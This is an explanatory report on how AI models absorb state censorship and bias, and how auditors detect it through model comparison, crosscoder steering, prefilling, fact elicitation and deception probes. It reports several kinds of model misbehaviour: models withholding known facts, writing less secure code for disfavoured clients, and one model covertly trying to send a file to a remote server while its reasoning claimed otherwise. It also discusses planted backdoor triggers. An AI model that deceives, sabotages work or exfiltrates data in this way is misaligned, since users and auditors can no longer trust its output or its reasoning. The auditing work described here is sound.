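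Missing text is harder to deal with than scripted text. A developer can search for official phrases and delete them, but to make up for censored articles, it would have to find independent accounts and add them. Waight and colleagues note that this is becoming more difficult, because state media articles are usually free to read, while many independent publishers charge readers. Some, including the *New York Times*, have sued to keep AI companies from using their work.

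### What changing the model or publishing the data can do

State media in the training data can affect a model's answers without a government giving the developer orders or the developer favouring a government. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, but their models gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese. A user who switches from one of them to another company's model, or to downloaded weights, will probably get a model trained on much the same web text.

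The choice of developer still matters. When Waight and colleagues compared R1 with GPT-4o, R1 gave the more favourable answer about China for 99% of their questions. Training data and the political training that produced R1's refusals may both contribute to that gap. Someone who switched from R1 to GPT-4o would encounter much less official Chinese opinion, but still some.

The risk to the civic group with its housing files depends on where it works and what it asks. These studies mostly tested models' opinions, such as whether a country's courts are corrupt or its leader is a dictator, and did not test whether a model misreads a council's minutes. A group in a country with a controlled press should still be wary of asking a model in the national language for background on the institutions it is investigating.

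The influence could also become deliberate. In Good Authority, the researchers write that they have no evidence that governments have tried to steer AI models through the web, but they expect some to try. A government that already scripts the news would only need to publish more of it where web crawlers can find it. Other institutions could do the same. In a smaller study of vaccination schedules, the *Nature* team found signs that public health authorities also influence what models answer in their countries' languages, which may be welcome to someone asking when to vaccinate a child.

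Publishing training data lets outsiders check it for state media. With CulturaX, they could count the matching documents, see which subjects they covered and find out which sites they came from. The dataset's creators had already cleaned it and removed duplicates, but the 3.1 million matching documents remained. Anyone who trains a model on it without further filtering will include them.

Developers of open-weight models usually disclose little about their training data. Meta reported using Common Crawl for the first Llama, and it published enough about the languages in Llama 2's data for Waight's team to know that little of it was in Chinese. Meta later declined to explain how it selected its data, and DeepSeek did not disclose what data it used to train R1. Developers of closed models disclose no more. According to Ahmed and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic said only that the models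 tested were trained on "publicly available data", among other sources.

Outsiders who have only a model's weights can repeat the Llama experiment on it or test it for memorised phrases. They cannot count the state-scripted articles in its training data or find out whether its developer tried to remove any.

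## Whether Qwen, Llama and gpt-oss can check one another

Someone who trusts no single developer could compare models from several. Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI have published the weights of Qwen, Llama and gpt-oss, respectively. The three companies compete with one another, and only Alibaba is Chinese. If all three models give the same account of a housing contract, that account seems unlikely to be the product of one company's politics. The civic group could run all eight thousand documents through each model and read only the ones on which the models disagree.

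Disagreement between models is useful whatever its cause. If two models disagree about whether a refusal letter came from a computer program or an official, at least one is wrong, and a volunteer can read the letter to check. Agreement is harder to interpret, because matching answers are evidence only to the extent that the models were unlikely to make the same mistake. Similarly, two newspapers confirm each other's story only if they did not both copy it from the same news agency. Rival companies' models may well make the same mistake, because the companies train on much the same web pages, including state media, or because one company trains its model on another's outputs.

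### Looking for differences inside the models

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares models' internal activity rather than their answers. Outsiders need the weights to do this. The paper compares Qwen3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B, and gpt-oss-20b with a small model that DeepSeek built on Qwen3-8B. Both researchers worked with Anthropic, which competes with the companies whose models they examined.

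A model turns each token into a list of numbers (2,880 of them in gpt-oss-20b) and updates the list layer by layer. A direction is a fixed pattern of changes across the list, such as a large increase in the tenth number and a small decrease in the three-hundredth. Researchers commonly assume that a model represents a concept by adding some amount of a particular direction to the list, and they call such a direction a feature. The lists for a sentence about a Taiwanese election might contain a lot of a Taiwan feature, some of an election feature and none of a hiking feature.

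Two models use different directions for the same concept, so nobody can compare their lists entry by entry. Jiralerspong and Bricken got around this in five steps:

1. They ran the same text through both models, half of it web pages and half chatbot conversations, and recorded the lists from a middle layer. One model may treat "1989" as a single token where another splits it into "198" and "9", so a program first matched up the pieces. This gave 100 million matched pairs.
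2. They trained a dictionary of 131,072 features to reconstruct both sets of recordings, using only about 200 features for any one token.
3. They reserved 5% of the dictionary for the first model and 5% for the second, and let the two models share the other 90%.
4. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 read the passages in which each feature was strongest, described what they had in common and flagged features that might matter for safety.
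5. The researchers tested promising features by changing their strength while the model wrote.

If **a** and **b** are the two models' lists for the same piece of text, the dictionary reconstructs them as

**a** ≈ Σ(shared) fᵢ**u**ᵢ + Σ(first model only) fᵢ**u**ᵢ

**b** ≈ Σ(shared) fᵢ**v**ᵢ + Σ(second model only) fᵢ**v**ᵢ

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i, and **u**ᵢ and **v**ᵢ are its directions in the two models. Training reduces the combined squared error of both reconstructions. A feature that helps reconstruct both models reduces this error more than a feature that helps with only one, so an ordinary dictionary tends to miss features that only one model has. Reserving part of the dictionary for those features corrects for this.

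A feature that appears in text about Tiananmen Square may still have no effect on what the model writes about it. To find out, the researchers "steered" the model, replacing its list **x** with

**x**′ = **x** + α m **d**

where **d** is the feature's direction and m is the greatest strength at which the feature occurred in the recordings. Setting α to 1 adds the feature at that strength, and a negative α subtracts it.

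### What the researchers found in the three models

Researchers found a feature in Qwen3-8B that they called alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Asked about the significance of 4 June 1989 in Chinese history, the unaltered model said it could not provide information on the topic. When the researchers subtracted the feature, the model described the protests, the army's suppression of them and reports of civilian casualties. When they added the feature, it defended the government's actions as a way to maintain stability. Qwen's weights, like R1's, contained information that the model did not normally give.

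Llama-3.1-8B had a feature for American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is uniquely great. The unaltered model suggested Singapore, Norway, Switzerland, Finland and Canada when asked which nation is the pinnacle of human achievement. With the feature added at half strength, the model named the United States as a leader in economic power, technology, human rights and much else.

The two results differ in what they show about each model's ordinary answers. Qwen ordinarily gave a political refusal when asked about 1989, and subtracting the feature removed the refusal. Llama's ordinary answer did not mention the United States, and subtracting the American feature produced nothing the researchers could interpret. They showed that Llama has a direction that can produce patriotic boasting, but not that its everyday answers contain much of it.

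For each of these features, the researchers asked 30 questions at a range of steering strengths and had Claude rate the answers from 1 to 5. The ratings changed with the strength in the model that had the feature but barely changed in the other model. The researchers trained the divided dictionary five times in all, with different random starts or a smaller reserved share. The Chinese feature appeared every time and the American one four times.

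In gpt-oss-20b they found a feature that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening it made the model refuse, citing copyright concerns, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening it made the model attempt song lyrics and passages from novels it would otherwise have refused, though it mostly invented the words. This discovery is the best argument for the method because the researchers had no reason to expect it, whereas they had looked for political features after Rager and colleagues reported such censorship.

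They also found a Communist Party feature in DeepSeek's small model and regarded this as a replication in a separate Chinese model. But DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B, so the finding is weak evidence about Chinese models in general.

### Features that only seemed exclusive

Most of the features in the reserved parts of the dictionary matched no real difference in behaviour. Each part held about 6,550 features, more than 4,000 of them clear enough for Claude to describe. Claude flagged 251 of Qwen's and 351 of Llama's as worth examining. The great majority of these concerned violence, hacking, sexual content and other ordinary safety subjects. Many had a close match in the other model's part, and both models refuse requests on these subjects in similar ways.

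The team also scored how exclusive each feature was to one model. They translated the feature into the other model with a separately trained conversion, steered both models and had Claude judge whether the effects matched. All the main political features received the top score, but so did a Qwen feature for working out leap years and a Llama feature for descriptions of hiking trails, which Qwen can presumably also write. Jiralerspong and Bricken explain that "exclusive" means only that one model has a direction with no simple counterpart in the other, and that the other model may still represent the same concept in a different way.

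They recommend using the method to list candidates that someone must then test. Making the list took about 500,000 queries to Claude per comparison, so anyone who repeats the work the same way depends on a closed model to explain two open ones.

The method also directs attention away from what the models share. If Qwen and Llama had both learned to describe automated decisions as routine office work, that habit could fall among the dictionary's roughly 118,000 shared features, and a search for differences would not examine it.

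### Refusals that American models share

People without the skills to examine a model's internals can compare its answers. In the best recent test of this kind on American models, the Oversight Board found that they were more than twice as likely to refuse to criticise the authorities in countries with restrictive speech laws as in freer ones. The restrictive countries were China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand, Turkey and Cambodia, and the freer ones included the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Taiwan and Chile. The Oversight Board's *An Export We Don’t Want* says that the American organisation Freedom House rates all five restrictive countries "not free".

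The overall result hides large differences between models. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports how often three models refused to write a protest flyer about particular leaders. The researchers made the request five times for each leader. A dash means the article gives no figure.

| Subject of the flyer | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
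|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| King of Thailand | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| King of Cambodia | – | 5 | 5 |
| Crown prince of Saudi Arabia | 5 | 4 | – |
| Donald Trump | 0 | – | 0 |
| King Charles III | 0 | – | 0 |

Llama 4 Maverick is the open-weight model among them. It refused one flyer about Xi on the grounds that criticism of government leaders could be sensitive or illegal in China, although the request came from Australia, where such criticism is neither. But it wrote every flyer about Turkey's president, so its refusals do not simply follow the Board's division of countries.

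If Llama refuses to write a flyer about Xi, a user would learn more by asking it for one about King Charles than by taking the original request to Claude. If Claude also refused, the user might conclude that something was wrong with the request. Trying more models would help too, since Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for critical material. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro differ in what they refuse even though both come from Google, so the company is a poor guide to what a model will refuse.

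Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* reports that when the Board also asked the models for advice, they were more likely to advise users to support governments that permit free speech, and more likely to advise them not to protest against governments that restrict it. Some of this caution may be meant to protect users, since protesting is riskier in Riyadh than in London, but it doesn't help someone in Australia who wants to criticise the Saudi crown prince.

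Nicolas Suzor, who wrote about the results for the Board, stresses that the study does not establish why the gap exists. According to the academic network DCN, his possible explanations include biased training data, interactions between safety measures and a lack of care by developers. Comparing models can help more if the cause is safety measures than if it is biased training data. Safety measures vary from company to company, so another company's model may well lack the problem, while biased training data probably affects most models.

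### Refusals and omissions about politicians

Tests with a wider range of developers find more national differences. Buyl and colleagues collected about 300,000 descriptions of political figures from AI models for their paper *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) used part of this collection to study refusals and omissions, covering 2,371 political figures and 14 models from the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel. The prompt was "Tell me about" followed by a name, in the six official languages of the United Nations.

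Only 3.3% of the replies were refusals, but the models tended to refuse questions about different people. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often when asked about people born in Russia, while DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often when asked about people born in China. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. When asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, the son of the former American president, YandexGPT pointed the user to a web search. A user who tried several of these models could therefore avoid many of the refusals.

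Omissions are harder to detect than refusals, since someone first has to decide what an answer ought to contain. Noels and colleagues based this on what most of the models said. If at least 80% of them mentioned, say, that a politician had committed a certain crime, the researchers counted its absence from another model's answer as an omission. By this measure, Baidu's model rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but often left out information about them. The researchers warn that the models with the most omissions also tended to write shorter answers, and that the measure may make other countries' models look worse because most of the models compared were Western.

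This method applies the civic group's plan to biographies, and it has the same weakness. If most of the models leave out a crime, there is no consensus that it belongs in the answer, so none of them is counted as omitting it. The models reached a consensus on at least one crime for only 9 of the 57 figures born in China, so the method reveals little about the other 48.

### How often models make the same mistake

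Researchers need questions with known answers to test whether models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used the published results of two large multiple-choice tests. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same option on the questions that both got wrong.

On Helm, a Stanford test with 71 models and 14,042 questions, each question had three wrong options. If two models that both answered wrongly had picked at random, they would have chosen the same wrong option a third of the time, but the average pair did so 60% of the time. On a Hugging Face test with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options, the average pair chose the same wrong option 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random picks.

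Choosing models from rival developers reduced this agreement surprisingly little. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed only about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. The difference on the Hugging Face test was nearly 7 points, with almost 8 more if the models shared a basic architecture. Accuracy mattered more on Helm. The researchers' equation implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer to about 74% of the questions they both got wrong. A user who picks the best model from each of three companies may therefore get models that make especially similar errors.

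Models can easily pick the same wrong answer more often than random choice would predict, because examiners write wrong options to be tempting. People who miss a question also tend to pick the same option, so shared training data may not explain all of the excess agreement. The cause makes little difference to someone relying on the models, because two models that give the same wrong answer are misleading either way.

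In a third test, 20 models rated how well job applicants' CVs matched job descriptions, and the researchers compared these ratings with their own for 450 pairs of CVs and jobs. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. Rating CVs is closer to the civic group's work than taking an exam is, but the figure may be too high. If the human rater judged a CV oddly, every model would appear wrong about it in the same direction.

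Kim and colleagues also had one model mark another's answers. The marker tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. For the same reason, having Llama review Qwen's labels would miss mistakes that both models make.

Such errors can also affect the people the models make decisions about. In the researchers' simulated job market, each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If twenty firms chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of them may have been poor candidates whom any sensible firm would reject, so error may not explain the whole gap. Still, an applicant whom one model underrates would not necessarily do better at a firm that uses another.

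### Whether models also have the same ideas

Before the civic group sorts its documents, it might ask several models why housing refusals have risen, to collect explanations worth testing. Similar answers could narrow the inquiry without being wrong. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argued that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. They gave more than 70 models 100 requests from real users and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They then converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum.

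The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3's answers were about as similar to those of GPT-4o, an American model (0.81), as to those of a Qwen model, which is also Chinese (0.82). When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the companies may share data sources or train on text written by other models, but they could not establish the cause.

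*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, September 2026) questioned how to interpret these numbers. Any two answers to the same request share a subject, a format and much of their vocabulary, so 0.8 is less extraordinary than it looks next to the score of about 0.11 for answers to unrelated requests. The paper found that pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs scored above 0.8. The lowest averages between models in *Artificial Hivemind* are therefore about what one would expect from models with different ideas.

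The critics left some of the similarity unexplained. Pairs of answers in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the critics' own pairs of answers with different ideas. The critics also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. Their main complaint is that nobody had asked people to do the same tasks, so nobody could tell whether models are more alike than human writers. Kim and colleagues cite some evidence on this for creative work, a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett that found models' answers were much more similar to one another than people's answers were.

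The critics also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. A group that wants unusual explanations for the housing refusals may therefore get more of them by asking explicitly than by adding a fourth developer's model to the comparison.

### Three models and eight thousand documents

A simple calculation shows how much shared errors can weaken a comparison. Suppose the group asks three models a yes-or-no question about each document: did a program make this decision? Each model is wrong on 20% of the documents. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together on

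0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

or 0.8% of the documents. Exactly two are wrong on 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 9.6%, so a majority is wrong on 10.4%.

Now suppose that half of each model's errors have a common cause, such as a standard phrase in the letters that all three misread. All three are then wrong together on 10% of the documents. On the other 90%, each must be wrong one time in nine to reach the same total of 20%, and these errors are independent. The share on which all three are wrong becomes

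0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101

and the share on which a majority is wrong is

0.1 + 0.9 × [3 × (1/9)² × (8/9) + (1/9)³] ≈ 0.131

| Result | Independent errors | Half of each model's errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| All three models wrong | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| Majority wrong | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| Models disagree | 48.0% | 26.7% |
| Share of unanimous answers that are wrong | 1.5% | 13.8% |

Majority voting still helps, with an error rate of 13.1% compared with 20% for one model. Unanimous agreement becomes much less useful. If the group reads only the disputed documents and accepts the rest, it will miss about 64 errors among the eight thousand documents when the models' errors are independent, and about 810 when half are shared. Shared errors also reduce the number of disputed documents from 3,840 to 2,133, so the models will look more reliable when their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy.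 Adding models would not solve this, because the shared 10% would remain.

The 10% is an assumption, and Kim and colleagues' figures cannot replace it. Those figures show how often wrong answers match, but two wrong answers to the same yes-or-no question always match. The group needs to know how often its models are wrong about the same documents.

The group can estimate how often the models share errors by reading some of the documents on which all three agree. Among 100 unanimous answers, it should find one or two errors if the models err independently and about 14 if half of their errors are shared. The group should read extra documents on politically sensitive subjects, where shared errors may be common without changing the overall rate much.

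### Choosing models to compare

Comparing models works best for finding a bias that one developer put into its model and another did not. Comparing Qwen with Llama can reveal a missing account of Tiananmen Square, and comparing gpt-oss with either may reveal an odd refusal about copyright. Comparison works badly for finding biases the models share because they learned from the same web pages or one another's outputs, or because their developers had similar ideas about what is safe to say. The developers' nationalities are only a rough guide to which biases their models share, as the flyers about Xi show.

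The group should therefore look at how the models were made as well as where. Qwen3-8B and the small DeepSeek model built on it come from different companies but started from the same weights. Adding Singapore's current Sea-Lion would bring in a third name, but that model also descends from Qwen. The group can also change a detail in the question, as the Oversight Board did with countries. If a model treats a letter from the city housing office differently when the letterhead names a private landlord instead, the group has learned that the named sender affects the model's answer, which a vote among three models could easily miss.

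These checks are possible because someone can read the letters and see who made the decision. No document settles the question when the group asks whether the city's courts are independent or its newspapers reliable. If the three models give the same answer, it may be based on little more than the same newspapers.

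## What independent auditors can find in downloaded weights

An auditor, meaning anyone outside the developer who examines a model's behaviour or internals, can study one model closely to look for errors that several models share, which comparing those models would not expose. Open weights make this much easier. They let Rager and colleagues run R1 1776 with and without rounding its weights, which they had to do to discover that rounding brought back its refusals.

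### Working on a fixed copy

An auditor of a hosted service sends it questions and reads the answers. The host may change the model halfway through the test, or run a filter that removes what the model wrote. With the weights, an auditor can:

- ask the same question thousands of times of a copy that nobody else can alter;
- record the model's internal activity while it writes;
- begin the model's answer for it, or train it further, and see what changes;
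- publish the test so that others can repeat it on the same file.

Days after DeepSeek released R1, Rager and Bau (2025) showed in *Auditing AI Bias* how much an auditor can learn by writing the start of the model's reasoning. When asked about the Tiananmen Square protests, R1 ordinarily replied that it was not sure how to approach that type of question. After Rager and Bau supplied the first few words of its reasoning, it described the protesters' demands, martial law and the army's use of force.

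With a different opening, R1 listed subjects it should avoid. In English it named seven, including Taiwanese independence and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. In Chinese it gave five much broader categories, such as any misconduct by the Communist Party. But the opening words already contained the claim that R1's training forbade sensitive topics, so the model may have just generated a plausible list. Rager and Bau caution that they do not fully understand how these lists relate to R1's behaviour. They also warn that if such methods are published, developers can train later models to resist them without fixing the problems they found.

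The weights do not show what text the developer used for training or what the developer intended. Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3 mentions 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and names general categories such as books and coding. But Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, part of a project that grades developers' disclosures, gives the company zero for explaining how it acquired the data. A download also leaves out the results of the developer's own tests. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* says that many Chinese laboratories withhold details of their internal safety tests.

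### Facts that Qwen withholds

When a model gives a false answer, it may lack the fact or may have learned not to give it. Auditors have trouble telling these cases apart because they rarely know what a model has learned. Researchers have therefore often trained models to keep a secret and then tried to extract it, as they did with three families of models for *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). With this method they know exactly what the model is hiding, but an artificial secret may be easier to find than behaviour a company trained into a product.

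Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, used Chinese open-weight models instead, mainly Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. They built their test as follows:

1. GPT-5.2 wrote 80 questions on each of 12 subjects that China censors, or 960 in all.
2. Qwen3-32B answered every question five times, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers for accuracy.
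3. The researchers kept 100 questions with very low scores, limiting the number from each subject. They used ten to adjust their methods and 90 for the test itself.
4. GPT-4.1-mini answered each question 20 times. The researchers broke its answers into single facts, discarded any that appeared fewer than three times, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash check the rest. This left more than 1,500 facts.
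5. Each model under test answered each question ten times. Gemini 3 Flash recorded which facts each answer mentioned or contradicted and gave it an honesty score from 0 to 100.

The researchers chose questions that Qwen answered badly, so their test overstates how often Qwen gives false answers about China. This hardly affects the test's purpose, which was to compare methods of getting better answers.

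Qwen's own answers provided the first evidence that it was withholding facts. When asked how Chinese policies had affected Uyghur cultural traditions, it usually praised the government for protecting them but occasionally described restrictions. The researchers found stronger evidence by fine-tuning the smaller model on honest answers unrelated to the censored subjects. Its ten answers to each question together contained 26% of the facts before this training and 73% afterwards. The training examples did not contain those facts, so the model must have learned them earlier.

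Two other methods worked well without any training. In one, the researchers placed 16 general-knowledge questions, with the model's own correct answers, before the sensitive question. In the other, they gave the model plain text to continue instead of a question in chat format. A chatbot's post-training mostly uses the chat format, so the behavior it teaches may be weaker in plain text. Hosted chat services usually add that format automatically, so this method is easier for someone who runs the weights themselves.

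Methods that work on artificial secrets do not always work on real censorship. Earlier studies reported that models revealed secrets when asked to write the user's next message, but with Qwen this produced less honest answers than simply asking the question.

Some of the successful methods may have worked mostly for reasons other than making the model more honest. Filling the conversation with unrelated exchanges also helped, as did fine-tuning on an ordinary collection of instructions and answers. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that such methods make it harder for the model to hide information. This might help explain why some of the Japanese derivatives of Qwen had lost most of its refusals, although their developers had apparently not set out to remove them. But Qwen's honesty scores fell when the researchers used the same instructions with answers written by a DeepSeek model.

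No method removed all the false statements, so the researchers also tested ways of detecting them. The simplest was to show Qwen its own answer as if another model had written it and ask whether it was accurate. Both Qwen models did this nearly as well as GPT-4.1-mini, the researchers' uncensored standard. Asking Qwen whether its last answer contained anything inaccurate was less reliable. The larger model did fairly well, but the smaller one reported inaccuracies more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

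The researchers also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. If **x** is the list of numbers in one layer of the model, the probe estimates the probability of deception as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w** · **x** + b))

where training sets **w** and b. They trained it on 306 pairs of examples, with the model under instructions to be honest in one of each pair and deceptive in the other. None of the examples concerned China. On the smaller Qwen model, the probe detected false answers about censored subjects nearly as well as asking the model did, and at lower cost. It did worse on the larger one. These comparisons left out answers for which the measures of honesty conflicted, and a reader would probably find many of those the hardest to judge.

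The two methods that need no training also worked on much larger models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. All three began with honesty scores below 30, and both methods raised those scores considerably. The models refused less and made fewer false statements. Because of the models' size, the researchers did not fine-tune them or examine their internals. Auditors without expensive computers may have to rely on questioning the largest open-weight models through someone else's host.

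### Code that varies with the client

Three companies have reported that Chinese models write worse software for some clients than for others. Auditors would be less likely to check for this than to ask a Chinese model about Tiananmen Square. The security firm CrowdStrike reported it in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), and the American government contractor Booz Allen did so in *What’s in America’s Code?* (2026). Hirundo's results appear in the Russian-language article *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026).

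| Test | Model | Clients compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | DeepSeek-R1 | None named, and an industrial control system in Tibet | Severe flaws in 19% and 27.2% of answers |
| Booz Allen | Qwen3-Coder | None named, and a US government agency | Vulnerability score 130% higher for the agency |
| Hirundo | Qwen3-Coder | A Chinese client and a US defence contractor | Vulnerabilities in 59% and 70% of apps |

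CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks and described the client in 121 ways, including one that named no client. It ran every combination five times on each model. It used R1's raw weights, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not have affected the result. When the prompt named no client, R1's code was about as secure as that of a comparable Western open model, which had flaws in 16% of its answers, according to Lawfare.

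The Tibetan figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Of 250 answers, 68 had severe flaws, compared with about 48 expected at the baseline rate. If the baseline also rests on 250 answers, chance alone would produce a gap this large in roughly one comparison in 35, and CrowdStrike compared 120 descriptions with the baseline. CrowdStrike's more general finding is better evidence. Code was significantly less secure when the prompt mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, the subjects one would expect to have this effect if political training were responsible.

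R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. CrowdStrike could read R1's reasoning and found that the model often planned the software in detail before refusing to write it.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that political training taught R1 to associate certain groups with bad things, and that this association then affected unrelated work. Researchers have documented a similar effect, known as emergent misalignment. Colville's *The Central Military Commission on AI in the Army* describes a *Nature* study in which a small amount of dangerous training data led models to give dangerous answers on many unrelated subjects. The study tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Nobody has shown that this happened in R1. Naming an unusual client might also make a model's code worse,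 even without any political association. An auditor could test this by naming a bank in Bhutan instead of one in Tibet.

Booz Allen reused CrowdStrike's basic prompt on newer models. Three of four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code for an administrative program when the client was a US government agency. The increase was 130% for Qwen3-Coder but only 5% and 20% for the other two. The code from Claude, the only American model, became more secure. Kimi K2.5, the fourth Chinese model, showed no change. According to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026), it also had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five, so a buyer who judged code quality by nationality would have rejected the model with the best score.

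The 130% figure comes from one task, and Booz Allen repeated its key tests up to 15 times each, so the figure is probably based on a few dozen programs at most. It also compares a government client with no client. A model might write a more elaborate program for any government, which would create more places for errors. Comparing an American agency with a Chinese or Brazilian one would separate the effect of the country from the effect of government work.

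Booz Allen compared how often different models refuse requests. It asked them, for instance, to build software that detects either Chinese or Russian state hackers. Its technical appendix gives average refusal rates on the China-related tasks of 8% for DeepSeek V4-Pro, 32% for Kimi, 54% for Qwen3-Coder and 80% for MiniMax M2.5. The appendix also states that every Chinese model refused the China version and accepted the Russia version "in all cases", which cannot be right given these rates. The rates still suggest that some of these models refuse much more readily than others.

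Hirundo avoided one weakness of Booz Allen's comparison by naming a client in both cases. It also reported that the gap disappeared after it modified the model. The gap could have closed because code for the American contractor improved or because code for the Chinese client got worse, and only the first would help anyone. The 11-point gap is also hard to interpret without knowing the number of apps. With 100 apps for each client, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

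All three companies could profit from these fears. CrowdStrike sells protection against insecure software, and Hirundo sells modified models. Booz Allen recommends banning Chinese models from American government work and says it has invested in the tools needed to test them. It concedes that it has no proof of intentional flaws and calls its results a snapshot from a single experiment. None of the three tests exactly replicates another. Booz Allen and Hirundo both tested Qwen3-Coder but compared different clients and measured flaws differently, and CrowdStrike tested another model. Together, the tests make it fairly likely that some models write worse code for certain clients, but they do not establish how much worse.

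### Rare behaviour and untested conditions

A model can appear safe when tested only with political questions and still show biases in the code it writes. CrowdStrike found such biases in the 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 into Llama, and they were often more extreme than R1's. Yet Naseh and colleagues had found almost no censorship in DeepSeek's distilled models, and Casademunt and colleagues left the 70-billion-parameter one out of their study because it made far fewer false statements than R1.

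Some behaviour is so rare that a reasonable test will probably miss it. In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a test file to an Alibaba server in Beijing when asked only to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model's written reasoning indicated that it would not do such a thing, so reading it would not have warned a user. The attempt failed because the test computer had no internet connection. CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* reported that the behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, and that Cohere, which competes with Qwen, could not determine whether it was deliberate.

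If a behaviour occurs in a fraction p of actions, the probability that an auditor misses it in n independent tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model misbehaves in one of every 100,000 actions on average, an auditor who tests 10,000 actions has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The auditor would need to test about 300,000 actions for a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once. A service could produce up to 100 cases a week if it performs ten million actions in that time.

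This calculation assumes that the behaviour can occur in any test. If it depends on a particular client, language or phrase, no number of tests without that condition will reveal it. CrowdStrike tested 121 of the 225 possible combinations of organisations and political settings on its lists. A real user might mention a client that appears on neither list. Researchers have also planted triggers in models, so that the models behave normally until a chosen word or situation appears.

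Open weights let others investigate Cohere's claim instead of relying on a competitor's word. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* reports that Cohere published records of its tests and a script for reproducing the behaviour. Critics objected that Cohere had steered Qwen towards the behaviour in a follow-up experiment by typing the beginning of a network command and letting the model complete it. Cohere replied that the original attempt had happened without such help.

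Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that several security companies then reproduced the behaviour. One of them, Zenity Labs, found no clear trigger, which a deliberate backdoor would probably have. The companies thought an accident more likely but could not rule out a backdoor. The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* gives a plausible innocent explanation. If Alibaba trained the model on practice tasks that stored files on the company's servers, the model could have learned to save files there by default. Confirming this would require Alibaba's training records, which are not in the weights.

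The finding also qualifies the claim that a developer cannot monitor a model running on the user's own computer. A model can send data out only if the user lets it run commands on a machine with network access, as people often do with coding assistants. The civic group can sort its documents without giving the model commands to run or network access, so it can disconnect the computer from the network.

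### Models that write and grade the audits

Auditors of open-weight models often depend on closed ones. In the study of censored Qwen models, OpenAI's models wrote the questions, helped select them and supplied the facts. A Google model checked those facts and graded the answers. CrowdStrike also used an AI judge to score the code the models generated, since no team could easily read more than 30,000 answers from each model.

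The judge's mistakes matter most when they are more common for one group of answers than another. CrowdStrike had a person score 85 of the answers and found that the judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. Suppose that it was right about 91% of flawed programs and 91% of sound ones, whoever the client was. If a share t of the programs is truly flawed, the judge will flag

0.91t + 0.09(1 − t) = 0.09 + 0.82t

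If the judge's errors are spread evenly across clients, two clients whose true rates differ by ten points will differ by only 8.2 points in its count. CrowdStrike measured a gap of 8.2 points for Tibet, so errors of this kind would mean the true gap was larger.

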